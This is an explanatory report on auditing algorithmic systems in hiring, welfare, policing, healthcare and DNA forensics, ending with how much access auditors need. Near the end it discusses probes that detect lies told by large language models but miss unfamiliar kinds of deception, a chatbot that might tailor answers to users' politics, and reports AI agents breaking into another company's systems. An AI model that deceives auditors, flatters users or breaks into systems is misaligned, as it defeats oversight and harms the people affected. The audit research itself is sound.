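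Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, says the software "discriminated" in these positions. The paper's claims are more cautious. Its data could not show whether the games predict good work or whether a fairer model would have served employers as well, and both questions matter in court. The study is strong evidence that pooling hides disparities, but weaker evidence that any particular employer broke the law. It covers only one vendor, whose games are quite unlike software that reads résumés.

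Even an audit of each job can miss disparities if it compares only the beginning and end of the process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that women made up 51.5 percent of the people registered and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, the impact ratio for women at the shortlisting stage was 0.79, and salary gaps persisted within 15 of 20 sectors. The agency's software was only partly responsible, since the agency's analysts chose search keywords, its staff shortlisted people by hand, and employers made the final choice.

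### When the same person loses everywhere

Group comparisons also miss people whom the same vendor's software rejects repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues found that 10 percent of people who applied to four pymetrics positions were recommended for none of them. If the rejections had been independent, at the data's average rate of 41.8 percent, only about 3 percent would have been rejected all four times (0.418⁴). Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were rejected every time, while independent rejections would have produced almost none.

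Part of the reason is that the vendor stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days, so one poor performance can count against her at several companies. In 42 cases, different companies also used the same model. The researchers ran about 900 applicants through 495 models and found that every applicant would have been recommended by at least 52 models. But an applicant who applied to positions similar to her own would have needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

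Some of these applicants may have been weaker candidates for every job, and the researchers had no measure of their ability. They compared their results with those of an earlier experiment, in which 83,000 invented applications went to 108 large American companies and the rejections looked independent. That comparison is limited because the invented applicants were designed to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ. Still, an applicant rejected by ten employers would normally assume that each of them had considered her.

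### Two ways to be wrong about a person

A selection rate doesn't measure whether the decisions were correct. If it later becomes known who had the predicted trait, an auditor can also compare the software's accuracy across groups. The false positive rate is the share of people without the trait whom the software flags, such as honest claimants given a high fraud score. The false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom it misses. The predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the trait.

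A predictive value is easy to confuse with a false positive rate. The finding that six in ten suspended claimants had committed fraud is a predictive value, and it does not measure how likely the agency is to suspend an honest claimant. If the agency deals with 40,000 honest claimants a year and suspends 800 of them, its false positive rate is 2 percent, even though 40 percent of its suspensions are mistakes.

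In 2016, the news organization ProPublica and the company Northpointe used different figures from this list to reach opposite conclusions about COMPAS, the program that had scored Eric Loomis in Wisconsin. ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and matched them with court records to see who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results for 7,214 defendants, counting a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending:

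| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to get a medium or high risk score. Northpointe answered that a given prediction was about equally reliable for both races. Both claims were correct for the same data. ProPublica replied that the test might look fair to the judges who use it but looks very different to defendants whom it wrongly labels as future criminals.

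### Why both sides could be right

The two kinds of fairness conflict whenever one group reoffends more often than another. In ProPublica's data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants were arrested again. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how such a difference forces error rates to differ too.

Let *p* be the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends, and let PPV, FPR and FNR be its predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate. Among *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the program correctly flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them. Since PPV is the share of flags that are correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying gives the number of people flagged wrongly, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

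FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a program has a predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 for each of two groups of 1,000 people. In one group, half reoffend. The program correctly flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders and wrongly flags 200 of the 500 others, so the false positive rate is 0.40. In the other group, 30 percent reoffend. The program correctly flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 120 of the 700 others, so the false positive rate is about 0.17.

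A person who would not reoffend is thus more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the group with more reoffending, even though the other two measures are the same for both groups. A better program can shrink this gap by making fewer mistakes, but only a program that never flags anyone wrongly can eliminate it while keeping the other measures equal. If the designers lowered the false positive rate in the group with more reoffending from 0.40 to 0.17 and kept the predictive value at 0.6, the program would miss 74 percent of reoffenders in that group, compared with 40 percent in the other.

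The base rates in the equation may be wrong. ProPublica counted new arrests, which, like PredPol's crime records, partly reflect police choices. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the 51 percent reflects policing, and COMPAS looks more accurate about Black defendants than it is.

ProPublica also made a mistake in assembling its data. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the true two-year reoffending rate was 36.2 percent, not the 45.1 percent in ProPublica's data. The correction hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. But it lowers the predictive value, which matters to a judge deciding how much weight to give the score. With the corrected base rate and ProPublica's error rates for all defendants, only about 52 percent of the people COMPAS flagged would have reoffended, rather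 than 61 percent.

### Who chooses the measure?

If a law had required only that COMPAS be "free of bias", Northpointe could have cited predictive values to show that it passed, and ProPublica could have cited false positives to show that it failed. Legislators have to name the measure or say who will. If they leave the choice to a regulator, the regulator should make it before seeing the results, because otherwise the vendor will lobby for the measure that makes its system look best.

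The case for using the false positive rate is strong when a mistake can deprive someone of liberty or income, because the rate measures the risk to people who have done nothing wrong. But different base rates alone can produce a gap in that rate between groups, so a gap justifies investigating the software and how officials use it but does not by itself prove a fault in either. A regulator could require all three figures and set a limit on only one.

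The choice also depends on what an auditor can find out. An employer never learns how well rejected applicants would have done, so auditors cannot calculate a false negative rate and use selection rates instead. The fraud score has a similar problem because the agency investigates only high-scoring claims. To estimate how much fraud the software misses in each group, someone must also investigate a random sample of low-scoring claims.

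### Missing data on race and sex

To make any of these comparisons, the auditor needs to know who belongs to which group. In the pymetrics records, race was missing for 60 percent of applicants and sex for 52 percent. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask for this information, and applicants could decline to answer. Fewer than half of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test for adverse impact against Black applicants. Bommasani and colleagues think they undercounted the people affected. That is probably right for the totals, but the missing data could have made the percentages too high or too low.

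Missing answers can even hide a disparity completely. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 white applicants and 35 of 100 Black applicants, so the ratio of selection rates is 0.7. If 30 of the rejected Black applicants had left the question about race blank, the auditor would see 35 selected out of 70, and the ratio would be 1. An auditor can guess race from names and addresses, but the guesses will be wrong for many people, and the pymetrics data did not include names.

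American employers may soon have to keep less of this information. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed to end the reports in which employers give the race and sex of their workforce. The requirement covers tens of thousands of private employers, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years* (2026). The commissioners voted two to one to publish the proposal, but the law firm Seyfarth noted that the vote did not itself end the reports. The National Law Review cites an EEOC estimate that the reports cost employers about $273 million a year.

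Losing those reports would do limited harm to audits of hiring software, because the reports count employees but not rejected applicants. The EEOC's separate plan to drop the rule that employers keep records allowing a comparison of their selection methods by race and sex would do more harm. The National Law Review advises employers to keep analyzing such data under attorney-client privilege, which would let them find a disparity without the public learning of it.

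Collecting demographic data carries risks. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, worries about information on race and sex reaching the people who make hiring decisions, according to Seyfarth. A leak could expose applicants, and a published table can identify someone if it shows that a small employer rejected its only Native American applicant. A welfare claimant may also have good reason not to give more personal information to the agency that investigates her. An employer or agency can reduce these risks by having a separate body hold the answers, link them to decisions by a code number and publish only totals for groups above a minimum size.

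The auditor does not have to ask everyone their ethnicity, either. If the fraud-score agency has 100,000 claimants and suspends 2,000, the auditor could survey those 2,000 and a random 2,000 of the rest. Suppose one ethnic group makes up 30 percent of the suspended claimants and 15 percent of the others. Its members are then about 2.4 times as likely as other claimants to have their benefits suspended. The estimate depends on who replies, though, and people who have just lost their benefits may not answer a letter about their ethnicity.

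## What must an audit examine besides group comparisons?

An agency that suspended benefits by lottery would treat every race and sex alike, and an auditor who only compared groups would pass it. Group comparisons show who bears the burden of a system's decisions, but not whether there are good reasons for those decisions. To find that out, an auditor has to look at what the system's score predicts, where its data come from, whether the code follows the law, and what the staff do with the result. Readers of the audit also need to know how strict its standard was.

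### Is the score predicting the right thing?

Many American hospitals run programs that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses, and they use software to choose who gets the limited places. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, a 2019 paper by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, describes a serious fault in one widely used product. The researchers obtained the scores, medical records and costs of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software automatically put forward anyone with a score in the top 3 percent. It did not use race, but at that cut-off Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

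The fault was in the target, the outcome that designers train software to predict. The program was meant for people with the greatest medical needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost the following year. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a very sick Black patient got the same score as a healthier white one. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients.

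The usual group comparisons would not have revealed this fault. Black patients made up 12 percent of the sample and 17.7 percent of those above the cut-off, so the software selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. The researchers found the fault only when they compared the scores with diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure readings.

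In a simulation, researchers swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes this increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, and so appears to overstate how much a better target would have helped.

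Obermeyer and colleagues also trained new models with different targets. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1 percent when the model predicted total cost, 21.0 percent when it predicted the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 percent when it predicted active chronic illnesses. A better target nearly doubled the Black share but left it well below 46.5 percent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health and cost. In the manufacturer's data, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores, and the new target cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. An auditor who reported only the disparity would not have told the manufacturer what caused it.

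Giving a model more information about each person does not necessarily make up for training it to predict the wrong outcome. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses the example of two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighborhood. If the neighborhood has little effect on how people behave, the person who lives there has probably committed fewer offenses than the other, because police there catch a larger share of offenses. But a model trained to predict arrests will give that person the higher score, since they are more likely to be arrested again. In that case, adding neighborhood to the model makes it worse at predicting crime, even though it predicts arrests more accurately.

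The researchers who tested this idea on arrest records had to simulate the offenses, because nobody can observe every crime. Their test on health data is stronger. They used an artificial version of the hospital's records, which Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of the real ones to protect patients' privacy, and trained two models to predict cost. The first used 150 facts about each patient, including past costs and demographic details, and the second used only the 128 facts about current health. The second model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the next year.

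Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to document who chose a system's objective, what alternatives they considered and which proxies they used for what they cared about. For the fraud score, the auditor would have to find out what counted as fraud in the old cases the vendor used to set the points. Suppose the agency had recorded fraud whenever a claimant failed to answer a questionnaire within ten days, as Michigan's did. The score would then partly predict who misses mail. Shelter residents would score high, and the score would look accurate when checked against the agency's records. The auditor could discover this by reading a sample of the old files.

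### When a system produces its own evidence

Data can also mislead because the system helped create them, as critics said of PredPol's crime records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) presents a simple mathematical model of the problem. In 2024, the *Notices* published *Predictive Policing*, an introduction to the subject by Johnson, McKenzie and Wong, two of whom had signed the 2020 letter.

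In a simple model, an officer patrols one of two areas each day. An urn contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B, and the mix represents the department's current beliefs about where crime happens. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching area. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of that color. She learns nothing about the area she did not visit.

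Suppose crime is equally common in both areas, so each should get half the patrols. In the model, area A's share instead settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution, whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With one ball of each color, every share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. If the urn starts with 30 red balls and 10 black ones, perhaps because police have always concentrated on area A, its share will most likely settle between 60 and 90 percent. Years of new data will not correct the error, because each area produces records in proportion to its patrols.

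Now suppose a visit to area A has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime and a visit to area B has an 11 percent chance. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols eventually go to area B. If the urn starts half red, about 47.6 percent of the first new balls will be red, which is area A's true share of the crime. But once the urn is 47.6 percent red, only 45.2 percent of new balls will be red, and the red share keeps falling toward zero.

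The proof describes the very long run, and with rates this close the drift is extremely slow. With ten balls of each color at the start, area A would typically still get a quarter of the patrols after the officer had recorded nearly 1.8 million crimes in area B. If the rates were 10 and 20 percent, area A would typically fall to a quarter of the patrols after about 80 recorded crimes in area B, even though area A would have a third of the crime. When two areas have nearly the same crime rate, the department's starting belief is a greater danger in practice than the drift.

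Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by changing how the officer updates the urn. After finding a crime, she draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two balls she drew have different colors. Suppose 80 percent of the balls are black. She visits area B on 80 percent of days but keeps only 20 percent of the crimes she finds there. She visits area A on 20 percent of days and keeps 80 percent. Both products are 16 percent, so the difference in patrols cancels out. If *n*ᴬ and *n*ᴮ are the numbers of red and black balls, and λᴬ and λᴮ are the crime rates, the daily chances of adding each color are:

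red: λᴬ × *n*ᴬ*n*ᴮ/(*n*ᴬ + *n*ᴮ)²

black: λᴮ × *n*ᴬ*n*ᴮ/(*n*ᴬ + *n*ᴮ)²

These differ only in the crime rate, so the urn settles at the correct 47.6 percent red. A department could get a similar result by giving each recorded crime less weight in areas it patrols more. Either way, the department has to record where its officers went, and an auditor can check whether it does.

Crimes that residents report also weaken the loop, because the calls come in wherever the officer happens to be. If area B has more crime, area A's long-run share of patrols is:

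*x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ]

λ is area A's true share of the crime. κ is the weighted total of reported crime in both areas, divided by the weighted difference between the areas in the crime that officers discover. With rates of 10 and 20 percent, area A should get 33 percent of patrols. If the software gives reports and discoveries equal weight, κ is 3 and area A gets 27 percent. If reports have a tenth of the weight, κ is 1/3 and area A gets 9 percent.

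This gives some support to PredPol's defense that it used only crimes reported by victims, because the model has no feedback loop when the data contain no discovered crime. An auditor could test that defense, which Chiodo disputes, by counting how many records began with a call from the public. But reported crime can also skew predictions. Johnson and colleagues describe a study of Bogotá in which predictions placed too many hotspots in districts that reported a larger share of their crime and too few in districts that reported less. They also point out that the urn model assumes officers discover crime at its true rate, which is generally false.

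### Evidence from Los Angeles

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of PredPol's patented model, which the researchers behind the model ran with the Los Angeles police. In three police divisions, the software and a crime analyst each picked hotspots, and patrols received one set or the other at random. According to Johnson and colleagues, between 1.4 and 2.2 times as much crime fell within the software's hotspots as within the analysts'. At average patrol levels, patrols guided by the software reduced crime by 7.4 percent (4.3 crimes a week) compared with no patrol, and patrols guided by the analysts reduced it by 3.5 percent (2.0 crimes a week).

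CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, instead describes the 7.4 percent as the reduction compared with patrols guided by analysts. If Johnson and colleagues are right, the software's advantage over the analysts was only about four percentage points. The trial measured burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims often report, so it is weak evidence about offenses that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug dealing.

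Two of the researchers later responded to the charge of racial bias. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on days when patrols used the software with arrests on days when they used the analysts' hotspots. It found no statistically significant difference in the shares of arrests by racial or ethnic group.

Johnson and colleagues doubt that this settles the question. In the Foothill division, arrests on software days were 1.8 times as high overall but 4.5 times as high for Black people. Police there arrested few Black people on any day, so a statistical test could easily miss a real difference. The analysts are also a poor baseline, because their hotspots may have been biased already. The trial lasted only six to eight months in each division, and police used the software on only some of those days, so a slow feedback loop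 had little time to develop.

Mohler and others also proposed a version of the software that penalizes sending more patrols per person to one racial group than to another. An adjustable number sets how much accuracy the police give up for more equal patrols. The penalty could limit the harm from biased records, but it would not make the records more accurate, and someone would still have to choose the number.

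The fraud score can create its own feedback loop. The agency investigates only claims that score 80 or more, so every fraud it confirms resembles the frauds it already knew how to find. If the vendor retrains the software on those cases, other kinds of fraud never enter the data. An auditor already needs a random sample of low-scoring claims, and investigating them would also supply the missing evidence.

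### Does the code follow the law?

Some systems calculate what a statute prescribes rather than make predictions. An error in such a system, such as a wrong income limit applied to all patients, can affect every race and sex equally. Group comparisons would not reveal that error, so the auditor has to compare the program with the law.

An auditor can list every condition in the statute and find the rule in the program that applies it, then list every rule in the program and find its source in the law. The second step would have caught Colorado's invented income limit for cancer patients. The auditor then runs hypothetical cases through the program, as Citron proposed.

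The choice of cases matters a great deal. Take the simplified version of the Australian benefit, which pays $500 a fortnight minus 50 cents for every dollar of wages above $100. Suppose the auditor compares the correct benefit over two fortnights with the amount the software calculates by averaging wages, as Robodebt did:

| Invented claimant | Wages in each fortnight | Correct benefit | Benefit using averages |
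|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in both fortnights | $300, then $300 | $800 | $800 |
| Claims only in the second | $600, then $0 | $500 | $400 |
| Claims in both fortnights | $600, then $0 | $750 | $800 |

An auditor who tested only people with steady wages would pass the software. The second claimant's case reveals the false debts, because the software would bill her $100 that she does not owe. The third reveals a $50 error in the claimant's favor. Good test cases include irregular wages, claims that start or stop partway through a period, missing information, and amounts just above and below every limit. Old files are also useful because they contain combinations of circumstances that auditors may not think to invent.

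Sometimes the law has no single right answer. A statute might excuse a claimant's late reply for "good cause", and a programmer might turn this into a list that includes hospital stays but leaves out evictions. The auditor can't declare that list right or wrong, but should report who wrote it and whom it excludes, so that a court or legislature can correct it.

A program can also make it easy for its users to break the law. Barcelona's public employment agency uses TalentClue, software that lets staff filter job candidates by sex and age, according to *Applied and Filtered*. In most circumstances, European law forbids employers to select people on those grounds. The agency keeps no record of which filters its staff use, so the auditor could not tell whether anyone had used them unlawfully.

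### What do staff do with the score?

The Barcelona audit covered the whole path from an employer's vacancy to a hire. Gemma Galdón-Clavell of the auditing firm Eticas examined about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairings from September 2017 to September 2022. She divided the process into seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who turns it into filters and keywords. The analyst searches TalentClue, which returns a list of profiles. The analyst then chooses a shortlist, and the employer makes the final decision.

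The audit found a gap in full-time jobs as well as in jobs with mid-range salaries. Analysts shortlisted 9.0 percent of women and 11.9 percent of men for full-time jobs, an impact ratio of 0.76. Women did slightly better than men for part-time jobs. An auditor who tested only TalentClue's search would have missed the drop in real estate and architecture, where women made up 27.0 percent of the candidates matched to vacancies but only 14.6 percent of those shortlisted.

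The records contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6 percent of Barcelona's labor force. The agency may have failed to reach older people, its searches may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the data. An impact ratio would not reveal their absence, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate.

Galdón-Clavell could not determine how much of each gap came from the software, the analysts or differences between candidates. The agency does not record the analysts' keywords, their reasons for rejecting people or the profiles that TalentClue left out. The data also did not include candidates' skills or experience. Analysts may take account of the hours a candidate wants, so the audit's argument that candidates' preferences cannot explain the full-time gap because analysts do the matching is too strong. The main lesson is that a public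 agency should record what its analysts do before it hires an auditor.

Obermeyer and colleagues had better evidence about the people who used the hospital's score. The software referred patients in the top 45 percent to their doctors, who saw further information and considered whether to enroll them. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 percent, and chance could easily explain the difference between the two figures. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have produced 26.9 percent, so the doctors corrected very little of the software's bias.

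An auditor could test the caseworkers who sign the fraud-score suspensions in a similar way. The auditor would take 100 old claims that scored above 80 but later proved honest, and give the same files to two randomly chosen groups of caseworkers, only one of which would see the scores. If the group that saw the scores suspended 70 of the claims and the other group suspended 20, the caseworkers would be following the scores over their own judgment, and the agency could no longer describe their signatures as a safeguard.

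### When the standard is too weak

Even an auditor who follows a recognized standard may leave out most of these checks. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied a standard for software that analyzes DNA from crime scenes. A sample often contains DNA from several people. The software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unknown person did instead. The makers of STRmix, one of the two leading programs, say that laboratories have used it in more than 690,000 criminal cases.

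Each laboratory must test the software before using it on real cases, and ASB 018, a standard issued in 2020, sets out what the tests should cover. Jin and colleagues treated these tests as audits. They collected five public reports on STRmix, two from New York City and one each from Colorado, Maryland and Palm Beach County, Florida. They found that all five could count as compliant if the standard was read as generously as its wording allowed.

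None of the reports used the software's failures to set limits on the kinds of DNA sample it should analyze, although setting such limits was a central purpose of the standard. Courts rely on these limits. In *U.S. v. Ortiz*, a federal court excluded a result because the sample fell outside the range the laboratory had tested. In another case, a court counted compliance with the standard in favor of admitting the evidence.

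The laboratories also tended to leave the analyst's judgment out of their tests. Before running the software, an analyst must estimate how many people contributed to the sample, and a wrong estimate can change the result. Maryland and Palm Beach tested the software with the true number, which an analyst in a real case does not know. When New York used its analysts' estimates, they were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples. Maryland and Palm Beach therefore tested a more reliable process than the one that produces evidence for a jury.

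Maryland found that the software wrongly excluded up to 16 percent of true contributors and wrongly included up to 1.3 percent of other people. Maryland called this performance "as expected", but had not said beforehand what error rate it would accept. It tested only 17 five-person mixtures. Even if a program handled all 17 correctly, its true failure rate on such mixtures could still be as high as 16 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

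Jin and colleagues blame the wording of the standard, which requires laboratories to "address" accuracy, "consider" the effect of wrong estimates and perform "sufficient" studies. A laboratory can therefore comply by doing very little. A stricter rule might require ten analysts to estimate the number of contributors in at least 60 mixtures of each size, and require the laboratory to publish the resulting error rates. It could also forbid the laboratory to use the software on mixtures of any size for which the error rate exceeds a preset limit.

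The study has important limits. Three of the reports are older than the standard, and only Maryland claims to have followed it. About 90 American laboratories use STRmix, so five reports may not be typical, and an official inspector might read the standard more strictly than the researchers did. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving this kind of software. The study is good evidence that a laboratory could satisfy the standard with a poor audit, but it does not show that STRmix gave a wrong answer in any particular case.

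### When is a new audit necessary?

When Palm Beach's laboratory tested version 2.6.2 of STRmix, it relied partly on its earlier tests of version 2.4 for one measure. That may be reasonable if nothing relevant changed between the versions, but someone has to show this.

A system's decisions can also change while its code stays the same. For example, lowering the fraud score's cut-off from 80 to 70 might add 3,000 suspensions a year to the existing 2,000. If only 900 of the new ones involve fraud, the share of suspensions that are correct falls from 60 to 42 percent, and the number of honest people losing benefits rises from 800 to 2,900.

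Changes in the data can have the same effect. If a large payroll company starts reporting wages by payment date instead of by the week worked, thousands of honest claimants will seem to have misreported their pay. The software will add points to their scores even though it is working as designed.

In Barcelona, the gap between the shares of men and women that analysts shortlisted shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting rates for everyone fell by about half over the same period, which explains only part of the change. Nobody knows what caused the rest, and nobody documented any retraining or deliberate correction. If the overall rates lay midway between those for men and women, the impact ratio rose from roughly 0.69 to 0.87, so an auditor would have reported adverse impact in 2017 but not in 2022.

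Cheaper checks between full audits can show when another full audit is needed. The agency can rerun its stored legal test cases on each new version, after updating the answers for any change in the law. It can also count suspensions, successful appeals and caseworkers' overrides every month. A full audit should follow any new target, cut-off or group of claimants, any major change in the data, and any monthly figure that passes a limit fixed in advance. Since the agency would be checking its own work, an independent auditor should sometimes repeat the counts from the original files.

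## How much access does an auditor need, and can trade secrets be protected?

An auditor can check an agency's count of its mistakes only if the agency hands over its case files. Answering other questions about the fraud score requires other material, some of which belongs to a vendor that may not want to share it.

| What the auditor gets | A question it can answer | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
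| Published documents | What does the vendor claim the score measures? | Whether the claim is true |
| Black-box queries, with only "pay" or "suspend" as the answer | Can a shared bank account alone get an invented claim suspended? | How many real claimants share an account |
| The scores for those queries | How many points does a shared account add? | Why the vendor chose that number |
| The program itself | Does any rule apply only to a rare combination of facts? | Whether the rule makes sense |
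| Training data (the old cases behind the points) | Were the old "frauds" proven, or did people just miss a letter? | How the score performs on this year's claims |
| Logs and case files | How many honest people did the agency suspend? | Why caseworkers signed the orders |
| Interviews with staff | Do caseworkers read a file before they sign? | Whether the answers are accurate, unless the logs confirm them |

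An auditor needs the case files even with full access to the software, but might never learn from the files alone which rule caused the mistakes.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) concludes that every auditor should have at least black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and see outputs. It suggests deciding what else an auditor needs by treating the audit as a statistical test of a specific claim. For a government system, the case files seem a better minimum because the agency already has them and they rarely contain trade secrets, although the auditor must protect claimants' privacy. This requires proper records to have been kept. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes documentation and system logs as the basis of "reviewability," and Colorado's benefits system had no such logs.

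### What test queries can miss

Suppose a fraud score depends on 40 yes-or-no facts about a claim. There are about 1.1 trillion combinations (2⁴⁰), so an auditor who submitted a million invented claims a day would need about 3,000 years to try them all. If each "yes" changes the score by a fixed amount, she can work out all 40 amounts from the scores of 41 claims, one with every answer set to "no" and 40 with a single answer changed to "yes."

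An auditor who tests the program by changing one fact at a time can't be sure that the points for each fact simply add up. The program might add another 30 points when a claimant shares an account, applied by phone and moved in the past month. Her tests would never trigger that rule, but she could see it by reading the program.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors of modern AI systems face a much worse version of the same problem. A neural network has no readable list of rules, but an auditor with white-box access (full access to the numbers inside the model) can still calculate which changes to an input are most likely to make the model fail. She can also retrain a copy to see whether abilities the developer tried to remove come back.

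Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might adjust its answers to please conservative or liberal users. An auditor who could only ask questions might collect thousands of neutral answers without ruling this out. If nothing in the model's internal state revealed the user's politics, that would be much stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't adjust its answers this way. They acknowledge that methods for reading a model's internal state are still imperfect.

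They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, which includes training data, documentation and the results of the company's own tests. With these, an auditor can trace a fault to its source and choose tests the company has not already run.

Companies have lobbied against deeper access. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and the hidden rule about phone applications shows why it is too broad. But their paper mostly surveys earlier research and does not measure how much each kind of access improves an audit.

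### Trading access for data and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access an auditor needs for three kinds of audit. For each, they trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model's internal workings the probe received, how many examples it could use, and how large it was, with size standing for the auditor's computing power. The fairness test covered 100 combinations of these resources, each run 64 times.

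That test used 1,650 small classifiers, programs that sort cases into two classes. Each learned from 5,000 invented cases, with five facts per case, one of which recorded membership in one of two groups. The researchers rewarded some classifiers for treating the groups differently and penalized others for it, so that the gaps would vary widely. They defined the gap as

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

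The researchers trained the probe to estimate this gap using 1,155 classifiers whose gaps they knew, tuned it on 242 others, and tested it on the remaining 253. They scored it by the average distance between its estimate and the true gap.

An organization under audit can falsify what it shows the auditor. The second test measured how well a probe could tell false responses from real ones on 1,500 small classifiers. The third used four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and the probe had to decide whether each reply was a lie. The score in both tests is the chance that the probe rates a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

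| Test | Effect of deeper access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, for probes of at least 10,000 parameters | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| False responses | Detection rises by about 0.19 on average, from 0.50 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies | The first internal layer adds 0.13 on average, and each later one 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without internal access and 0.06 with it | Adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

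The fairness result makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the auditor needs only those outputs to estimate it. Increasing the number of invented claims per group from 50 to 5,000 makes the typical random error ten times smaller.

In practice, the level of access is harder to separate from the amount of data than it was in the experiment, where deeper access revealed more about each query but did not allow more queries. An auditor with her own copy of the fraud-score program could run as many claims through it as she liked.

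A probe's ability to detect false responses depended on its access to the classifier. A probe that received only the classifier's final answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it used and however large it was. A probe with access to every internal layer had an average detection score of about 0.69 across all amounts of data and computing power, which is much better than guessing but far from reliable.

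When detecting lies, more data could partly make up for less access. A probe given 3,000 transcripts and no access to the model's internal state scored 0.90, while one given 100 transcripts and a single internal layer scored 0.92. A probe given both 3,000 transcripts and one internal layer scored 0.98. Full access raised the score by 0.21 for Mistral's model but by only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text alone.

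These scores fell sharply when the researchers tested the probes on other kinds of lies. The probes had learned from models instructed to deceive. With the most data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on that kind of lie but 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing, and deeper access made the results worse. An auditor with excellent access and a detector that performs almost perfectly in testing could therefore still miss a kind of deception she had not anticipated.

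Goyal and colleagues do not refute Casper and colleagues. An average gap depends mostly on common cases, which queries can cover, but Casper and colleagues were more concerned about failures that ordinary test cases never trigger. None of the three tests measured how well an auditor finds those failures. The fairness test is also easier than a real audit, because few auditors have a thousand similar programs with known gaps to learn from.

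The study's practical conclusion is that regulators should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose of an audit. Otherwise the company decides these terms under pressure. When METR investigated the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three researchers had six days in OpenAI's offices to examine seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

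### The case for secrecy

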